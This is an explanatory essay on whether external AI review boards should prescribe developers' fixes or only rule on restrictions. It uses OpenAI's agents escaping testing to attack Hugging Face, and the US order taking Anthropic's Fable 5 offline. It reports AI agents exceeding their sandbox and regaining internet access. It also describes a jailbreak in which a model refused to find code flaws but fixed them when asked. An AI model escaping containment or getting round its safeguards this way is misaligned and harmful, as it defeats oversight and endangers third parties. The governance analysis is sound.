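# Should an external review board direct an AI developer's fixes, or only rule on restrictions?

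## What a review board can decide, and which bodies have such powers now

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a review board is a body outside a developer's management that has the power to continue, change or lift a restriction on an AI system. A restriction is a binding limit on training, releasing or using the system. It may cover a single feature or group of users, or shut the system down. Companies and governments have set up or proposed several bodies with some of this power, but they differ widely in how much they can decide and whom they can bind.

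Much of the disagreement concerns what happens once a restriction is in place. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little human guidance, breaks out of its test environment, and a board orders the developer to keep it offline. Weeks later, the developer reports that it has repaired the fault and asks to switch the agent back on. The board could agree, refuse, tell the developer what result it wants to see first, or tell the developer what to repair and how. If it prescribes the repair, it takes over part of the remediation, the work of removing the fault, and will later have to judge a repair it designed.

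The three main positions differ on how much control the board should have over fixes. A ruling-only board decides whether the restriction continues and gives its reasons, but has no say in how the developer fixes the fault. A directing board can order a particular fix. Under the compromise, the developer writes a remediation plan, and the board sets conditions and then approves or rejects it.

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in the summer of 2026 and, as far as outsiders know, its own staff made it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, staff investigating suspicious activity by AI agents linked it on June 27 to a test of the models' hacking ability, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4 agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing on July 7. The agents then regained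 access to the internet, and around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. A reviewer with the power to delay testing until the patch was shown to work might have prevented the attack. But the reviewer might also have accepted the patch, since OpenAI's own staff did not yet understand what the agents were doing.

### Evaluators, auditors, supervisors and regulators

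The phrase "independent oversight" covers at least four different jobs, and only two of them include any power to stop a system.

An evaluator tests a developer's models but usually cannot stop the developer from acting. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which the government tests their powerful models, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A presidential order of June 2 went a little further and asked developers for access to certain models up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. The order describes this review as voluntary, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work with access inside a developer, and they usually cannot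 stop the developer either.

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's controls meet a standard, or work as the company claims. If an evaluator reported that a model escaped from its sandbox (a sealed test environment) in three runs out of a thousand, an auditor would check whether the monitors that should have caught those runs were working. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

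Supervisors can intervene in a particular company by holding back a release, demanding information or requiring a change. A review board is a supervisor in this sense, though it will usually depend on evaluators for its facts.

A regulator makes rules for a whole industry and enforces them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, is unusual because companies write much of what the state enforces. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published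 safety framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union also relies on such frameworks. Its AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU AI Office.

One body can hold several of these roles, which causes some of the confusion. In September 2026 California enacted a scheme for certifying "independent verification organizations". The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says they will review models for safety risks and also "make recommendations to address identified risks". An organisation that recommends a repair and later tests it is engaged in self-review. So a body with no power to order anything can still face a weaker form of the problem that arises when a board directs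 fixes.

### Six powers, from a bare answer to a prescribed fix

The powers a review board might hold fall on a rough scale, from those that leave the developer's engineering alone to those that take it over. The agent that broke out of its test environment can serve as the example throughout.

- A bare yes or no: the board tells the developer that the agent stays offline.
- A decision with reasons: the agent stays offline because the developer's monitors were not running when it escaped.
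- Outcome conditions, which state the result to be shown and leave the method to the developer: the agent may return once outside testers have failed to make it escape in 10,000 attempts.
- Ordering tests or investigations: the developer must hand its activity logs to an outside laboratory, which will reconstruct how the agent got out.
- Plan approval: the developer submits a design for a new sandbox, and the board accepts or rejects it.
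- Prescribing the fix: the developer must disconnect its test machines from every outside network and retrain the agent without the data that taught it to look for exits.

A ruling-only board issues a decision, with or without reasons, while a directing board can also prescribe the fix. Under the compromise position, the board sets conditions on the outcome and approves the developer's plan for meeting them. The power to order tests is harder to classify because it gives the board information without changing the system. A ruling-only board could order tests without gaining any say over the fix, and the results would probably improve its rulings.

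A board can hold one power on this scale without holding the ones before it. For example, a charter could let a board prescribe fixes but give it no means of finding out whether they work. The boundaries between the powers are also unclear. The condition "no escapes in 10,000 attempts" leaves the method open, whereas "no network connection on the test machines" is worded as a result but effectively prescribes a method. A board that rejects four plans and accepts the fifth has come close to writing the fifth, and a developer will read a well-reasoned refusal as a list of repairs. Any rule that keeps boards out of remediation therefore has to set how specific their conditions and reasons may be.

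### Which bodies hold these powers

It matters just as much as a body's place on the scale whether it stands outside the developer and whether the developer must obey it. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier treat legal structure and binding force as separate choices for a company setting up such a board. They describe an external board as a separate legal entity tied to the company by contract. They observe that an ethics board usually cannot force a company's directors to do anything, though with the right powers it might veto or at least delay a model's deployment. Some early boards fared badly. Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned because the company had announced a plan for taser-armed drones in schools without consulting them first. Meta's Oversight Board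 makes binding decisions, but they concern content on Facebook and Instagram.

The table shows where the main existing and proposed American bodies fit. The "White House accord" is a set of voluntary commitments that six AI companies signed in September 2026.

| Body | Role | What it can do | Outside the developer? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Supervisor | Require mitigation measures, halt a release | Partly | Yes |
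| Board committees under the White House accord | Supervisor | See that the company fixes known faults | No | Voluntary commitment |
| External auditors under the accord | Auditor | Give an opinion on the company's controls | Yes, but the company hires them | No |
| Federal testing before release | Evaluator | Measure what a model can do | Yes | No |
| California's verification organisations | Evaluator and auditor | Review models and recommend measures | Yes | No |
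| California's emergency shutdown power | Regulator | Order a shutdown or a lesser limit | Yes | Proposed only |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Regulator | Restrict who may use a model | Yes | Yes |

None of these is an external review board with binding power. OpenAI's committee can bind the company but is only partly external. The auditors and evaluators are external but have no binding power. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes a binding order from an external body, the Commerce Department, against Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026. But the department acted under its general powers over exports and was not created to review a developer's repairs.

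### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It may "require mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission), which runs the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives these terms. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring on condition that it accepted them along with other commitments.

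On paper this reaches the far end of the scale, since a power to require mitigation measures would seem to include a power to name them. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, described a milder power to O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, saying that the committee can request delays "until certain mitigations are met". That could be an outcome condition or a prescribed fix, depending on who chooses the mitigations, which the quote does not specify.

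Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release. He gave more detail when he testified at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its questions and requests for data before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. By his account, the committee's power to ask for information has held up more releases than its formal power to request a delay. The testimony is good evidence that OpenAI listens to the committee, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the public does not know which models the committee delayed, what worried it, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime.

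The extent of the committee's authority before release is also uncertain. The Delaware terms mention halting a release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and still being tested. Oversight of "model development" should cover such tests, but OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the "safety and security" decisions assigned to the committee or published the nonprofit board's resolution on the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation into the attack.

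The committee is formally outside the company, since it answers to the nonprofit's board and Altman left it in 2024. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, with a right to observe meetings of the company's board. At the time of O'Brien's interview, the other three members also sat on the company's board. The Delaware terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board, and by September 2026 it had not named the second. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposes the restructuring, found no public sign that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff. Staff could exist without any public sign of them, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many there are.

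Even so, OpenAI's arrangement is more definite than most. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 20% on risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a strong but undocumented veto would score poorly, but outsiders would also have no written veto to hold it to.

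### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 divides these tasks among four layers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they reveal. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

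The accord thus separates finding a fault from getting it fixed, which is roughly what supporters of ruling-only boards want, but it gives the outside auditor power only to find faults. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors and can take no further step under the accord if they do nothing. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding. It also provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits that have little in common. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards, which may in time make the audits more alike.

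### California's proposed shutdown power

California has gone furthest towards an outside body that could stop a model against the developer's will, though so far only in a proposal. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom convened four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main recommendations. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

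UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that a shutdown would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk that humans will lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once. A developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to comply in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. After every order, the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

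The developer would keep the first responsibility for containing a fault. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language newspaper report, says the state would step in only where the danger is grave and the company cannot or will not act, with full shutdown as a last resort. Companies would prepare containment protocols in advance for halting training, disabling agents and cutting off access, and independent technical bodies would test these protocols periodically. The state would therefore order the restriction, and the developer would write the procedure for carrying it out. The report also says that nobody can easily disable a model already running on outside servers.

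According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* (2026), one idea open to the experts when Newsom convened them was to have independent third parties write the companies' safety plans, which is close to prescribing the fix. The recommendations that the governor's office listed in November instead leave the protocols to the companies and the checking to outsiders. The state would license these verification organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical competence. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the report recommends that the state consider assigning these auditors to companies, so that companies would no longer choose their own. The auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures and send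 regulators their unredacted findings, but would not decide whether a model runs.

All of this needs legislation, and California has no such shutdown power today. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a separate ballot proposal to create a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state body with authority to regulate the largest AI developers. The commission would be closer to a standing outside supervisor than an emergency power is.

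The proposed shutdown power also includes little detail on when to lift an order, the stage at which a review board would have most to do. Officials would rescind an order once the imminent danger had passed. This test does not require the developer to repair the fault, so on a literal reading a developer could meet it by taking the agent offline.

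## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to take Fable 5 offline, and officials in Washington then had to decide when to lift the shutdown. Anthropic had released the model on June 9, and the department restricted it and a sister model, Mythos 5, on June 12. On June 26 the department let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. Throughout the shutdown, the department had a review board's main power, because it could keep the models off the market until Anthropic satisfied it.

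Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to secure their own systems. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Any customer who got around those safeguards could therefore gain some of the abilities that Anthropic had held back.

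Much of the detailed record comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to present the fault as small and the repair as thorough. The government did not publish its order or the reason for it, as Just Security pointed out at the time. Outsiders know Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letters mainly through reporters who obtained copies.

### What the order restricted

The shutdown began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told about the jailbreak and his concern that other companies' models also had worrying hacking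 abilities. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter followed shortly after 5 p.m., and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off.

Lutnick used export-control law. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes his requirement that Anthropic obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, wherever that person was. US law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

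The department had never before used this power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Specialists doubted that export rules cover models that customers use remotely, since the model never leaves the developer's servers.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The two reports on the letter partly support this. According to Dawn, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He also explained how to apply for a licence. But neither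 report mentions a passage that identifies the jailbreak or states what fix would end the restriction, which was to last "until further notice".

Officials had apparently been clearer in conversation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks added that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the fault. He presented this account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a fix in 90 minutes.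 It would have had to withdraw the models to comply in time, and that may be all that Amodei refused to do.

### The reported fault

The jailbreak was simple. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and described the experiment in a statement quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Amazon's researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked several models to review both for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but when the researchers asked it to fix the code, it did. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the second request obtained much of what the safeguards had just denied. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

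Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same. It ran the tasks on other models and found that many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, attackers could still use other models to get what Amazon's researchers had obtained, despite the shutdown. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter to the government. Moussouris also signed it, so she was not neutral, although she had seen evidence that most other commentators had not.

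This comparison is good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a request that extracts harmless answers from easy code might extract dangerous ones from harder code. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. *白宫向Anthropic摊牌*, 张's Chinese-language account of the talks, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) concluded that users could get round the safeguards that kept them from Mythos's sensitive abilities. Both could be right, since the NSA reportedly found that the safeguards could be bypassed, while Anthropic found that this particular technique led to nothing dangerous. Amazon could have helped to settle the matter, but its spokesperson told Herrera and Nolan only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

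### From impasse to release

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts in AI security think no current model can meet that standard, and Anthropic had acknowledged this when it launched Fable 5.

Two days later officials told reporters that Anthropic had to fix the fault and stop arguing that the government was exaggerating it. According to 张, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had said they lacked the staff to trace every possible jailbreak of every model. Officials therefore left Anthropic to find and fix the faults, and wanted it to keep testing all its most advanced models and report the results. At about the same time the administration conceded that no model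 can be made completely jailbreak-proof, according to *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Will End*, which cites Politico. The two sides had also begun developing a way to grade how serious a jailbreak is.

The department then relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and attached a list of those partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not address Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, probably because the department could vet a list of institutions, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public and had to be safe for unvetted users.

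### The repair and its testing

Anthropic fixed the fault with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a model's conversations and stops it from answering when a request or reply looks dangerous. Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks an answer, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

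The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of tighter limits on coding tasks within days of the model's return. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that few dangerous ones would slip through. It calls this a safety margin, and believes that Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within that margin. On that view, the fix disrupts programmers' work but removed very little danger. Sacks disagreed, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

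Anthropic designed the classifier, "working closely with the government", and CAISI tested it. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not state who measured the 99% figure or how many variations of the technique the test included. A high score against one known technique is also weak evidence that the classifier would block a new one.

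CAISI reportedly also praised the old safeguards, which were in place when the department shut the model down. If CAISI thought them extraordinarily strong, overall weakness cannot be the reason Fable 5 was kept offline. Perhaps the department cared only about the one technique, or perhaps its leaders and testers disagreed. A published CAISI report could show which, and would also give the public a source for the verdict other than the company that passed the test.

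### Commitments beyond the repair

Anthropic also made promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments from Lutnick's June 30 letter, and Anthropic announced four of its own the same day. The table shows them alongside the classifier.

| Measure | Stated by | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Anthropic | The reported jailbreak |
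| Detect and address security risks proactively | Lutnick | Later faults of any kind |
| Inform the government of malicious activity | Lutnick | Misuse by customers |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for releases | Lutnick | Current and future models |
| Give officials early access to powerful new models and their safeguards | Anthropic | Future models |
| Share significant jailbreaks quickly, and new safeguards for independent testing | Anthropic | Later faults and their repair |
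| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Anthropic | The government's research and testing |
| Help to develop a voluntary security standard | Anthropic | The whole industry |

Only the classifier repaired the fault that led to the shutdown. The promises to look for risks and share new safeguards would help with the next fault, and the others go well beyond any particular fault. A body that can keep a valuable product offline may be able to obtain such promises whether or not they make the product safer. But Anthropic described its list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so some of it may have required little extra work. GMT8 Press (2026) reported on June 19 that Anthropic's executives had sent Lutnick their own proposal for closer cooperation and quicker repairs.

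Early access sounds like the most useful of the wider promises, since officials might find a jailbreak before the public can use it, but it may already have failed once to catch this one. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports a different account from officials, who complained that Anthropic had released the model without waiting for a planned government clearinghouse that could have approved it.

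In the letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the specific terms of the commitments have not been disclosed. A disagreement over release protocols could therefore, in principle, take a model offline even if nobody had found a fault in it.

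### The missing scale of severity

Anthropic and the government argued for two weeks about whether the jailbreak mattered, with no agreed way to decide. Anthropic compared Fable 5's answers with those of weaker models. Officials put more weight on the fact that someone had got past the safeguards. The lack of a standard also made the demand for a fix ambiguous, since a fix could mean blocking one technique, blocking every dangerous technique, or making the model impossible to jailbreak.

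After the dispute Anthropic proposed a scale of severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
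- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

In the early draft Anthropic published, the scores on the four criteria add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated level 0 without further scoring. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

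Amazon's technique would probably rate zero too, if Anthropic's tests are right. Asking a model to fix some code takes no skill, and anyone might think of it, so the technique would score highly on the last two criteria, but the scoring would stop before reaching them. Anthropic has thus made the criterion it relied on in its own defence the deciding one. That may well be the right choice, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But the result depends on which rival models the assessor uses for comparison and how hard the assessor tries to get dangerous answers out of the jailbroken model, so a developer should not be the only one to score its own model.

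With an agreed scale, both sides would have had to argue about evidence earlier. Officials would have had to show that the technique gave attackers something new, and Anthropic would have had to let others check that it did not. The scale would not have settled what repair was good enough, because it grades only the fault.

### Criticism of both sides

Critics objected more to how the department used this power than to its having it. *The Once And Future Fable #3* argues that the White House needs to be able to order a model like Fable 5 offline, and deserves some deference in an emergency, but that "fix this code" was not a jailbreak. Lawfare wrote that the order looked at best like an overreaction and at worst like part of a campaign to punish Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models. The government reportedly had no plans to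 put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were its only concern. Sacks denied that the order was linked to the earlier disputes.

But Anthropic had weakened its own position. It had spent months warning that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and Amodei had said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death", as The Decoder recalls. Officials who believed these warnings had some reason to be alarmed by a report that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had also lost the trust of security officials before the launch, according to Herrera and Nolan's summary of Washington Post reporting. It had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The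 NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It asked for a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and argued that this order met none of those tests.

### Whether officials asked for this fix

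The public record shows that Anthropic built the classifier and that the department lifted the controls afterwards, but not whether officials asked for a classifier. Some evidence suggests that they left the method to Anthropic. Sacks described a demand to fix the jailbreak without saying how, and the agencies had reportedly said they lacked the staff to look for faults themselves. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Lutnick's announcement that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That wording would fit plan approval, in which Anthropic proposed the fix and officials accepted it.

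Other evidence suggests that the government was more closely involved in the repair. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the new safeguards as part of Anthropic's agreement with the government. Anthropic considered the blocked behaviour routine defensive work and would have had little reason of its own to choose a repair that annoyed programmers. But a company losing customers every day might offer whatever repair was quickest. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that in September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked", but he was discussing the company's relations with the administration in general and did not specify the requests.

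It is also unclear how much the repair influenced the decision. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear of falling behind foreign rivals, though officials have not confirmed this. Officials may have specified the classifier, approved Anthropic's design for it, or asked only that the technique stop working. The exchanges between Anthropic and CAISI from June 12 to June 30 would probably show which, but they are not public.

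## The case for a board that only rules

If the Commerce Department had acted as a ruling-only board in the Fable 5 case, it would be clear that Anthropic chose the classifier and that officials decided only whether it justified lifting the order. Supporters of this arrangement argue that whoever runs a system must stay responsible for its safety, that the developer knows its own system best, and that a board should not design the fixes it rules on.

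Few writers on AI defend this whole position by name, but some come close. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, urge AI companies to accept binding decisions from an outside body and to reply publicly to its non-binding recommendations. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which already works this way. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want a named person inside the company to be responsible for each important decision, and a supervisor outside it to have the authority to stop the system.

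### Responsibility for safety

Nuclear safety has the most developed version of the argument from responsibility. The first principle in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) is that prime responsibility for safety rests with the person or organisation responsible for the activity that creates the risk. For a power station, this is normally the company that holds the operating licence. The company keeps this responsibility for the lifetime of the plant and cannot delegate it. Designers and contractors have their own duties, but these do not reduce the company's. The next principle requires governments to set up an independent regulator.

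The practical reason for the rule is that an operator makes far more safety decisions than any inspector can see. If its managers come to believe that safety means doing what the inspector asked, they may stop looking for faults the inspector has missed. AI developers are in a similar position. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including how the developer filtered its training environments and which incidents it classed as minor. They want the company to record who made each decision and who challenged it before anyone acts on it, so that individuals can't later attribute their decisions to a committee. A board that ordered a repair would take over one of these decisions, and the developer could blame the board if it went wrong.

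But the nuclear principle is not enough to support this argument, because it assigns responsibility without forbidding regulators to order specific measures. Under the IAEA's separate requirements for national regulators, governments must also make clear that an operator who complies with the regulator's demands keeps its prime responsibility. A regulator could then prescribe a fix and the operator would still answer for the result. Supporters of a ruling-only board must therefore also show that engineers check a design less carefully when somebody with power over them has ordered it. That seems likely, but the nuclear principle is not evidence for it.

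### Liability for a fix the board ordered

The argument also has a legal version, which is that a developer that follows a board's instructions might not have to pay for the resulting harm. The usual American reference is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer and argued, among other things, that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

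The Court held that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment when three conditions hold:

- The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to those specifications.
- The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing military equipment means trading safety against combat performance, and that the law leaves such choices to officials. Lawsuits against contractors would reopen those choices, and contractors would pass the cost back to the government. The first two conditions limit the protection to features that an official considered. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the manufacturer has still chosen the hatch design. The Court added the duty to warn because contractors would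 otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks.

This reasoning might also apply to the AI agent that broke out of its test environment. An order to disconnect the test machines from every outside network looks like a reasonably precise specification. A demand for 10,000 attempts without an escape specifies no design, so a developer that met it could hardly blame the board for the design it chose. On this view, the more exactly a board describes a repair, the better the developer's excuse. The duty to warn would limit the excuse only a little, because it covers just the dangers the supplier already knows about. A developer that expected this protection would therefore have less reason to search for other dangers.

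Plan approval could produce the same excuse. The test in *Boyle* depends on whether the government approved the specifications, and the Court declined a stricter version that would have excluded contractors who played a large part in the design. A board that studied and approved a developer's plan might therefore give the developer a better excuse than a board that only told it the results were not good enough.

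*Boyle* is untested on AI review boards, though, and there are good reasons to doubt it would apply. The decision protects the federal government's interests as a buyer of equipment. A private board that a company sets up by contract has no such interests, and neither does a state agency using the shutdown power California has proposed. Even the Commerce Department restricts a model as a regulator, not as a customer. A developer could still argue that following the board's order showed reasonable care, but American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence for the defendant, not as a complete defence.

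A legislature could also address much of the liability problem in the law creating a directing board, by providing that obeying the board's orders does not excuse the developer, as the IAEA recommends for nuclear operators. Liability is thus a reason to write the board's powers carefully, and a weaker reason to deny it the power to direct. But such a clause might seem unfair to a developer that had warned against a fix and was then ordered to carry it out, which could not happen under a board that only rules.

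### Knowledge of the system

Even a developer that understands its system badly will usually understand it better than a board that meets a few times a month, because the developer built the system, runs it every day and has the logs.

Meta's Oversight Board advised the company on cross-check, a programme that gives posts by certain prominent accounts extra review before Meta removes them. The Board recommended that employees from more than one team take part in the final step of adding an account to the programme's lists. Meta agreed with the goal but said that the extra staff would have to come from urgent cases elsewhere, and that it could reach the goal by other means, such as yearly audits of the lists. The Board also wanted Meta to let users apply for the protection. Meta refused, partly because it expected people to game the application process.

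Meta may have been right both times, since it knew its staffing and its abusers better than the Board did. But both replies also saved it work, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether they reflected better knowledge or convenience. A board that only rules partly avoids this problem, because it can wait to see whether the lists improve without deciding whether audits work as well as a second reviewer.

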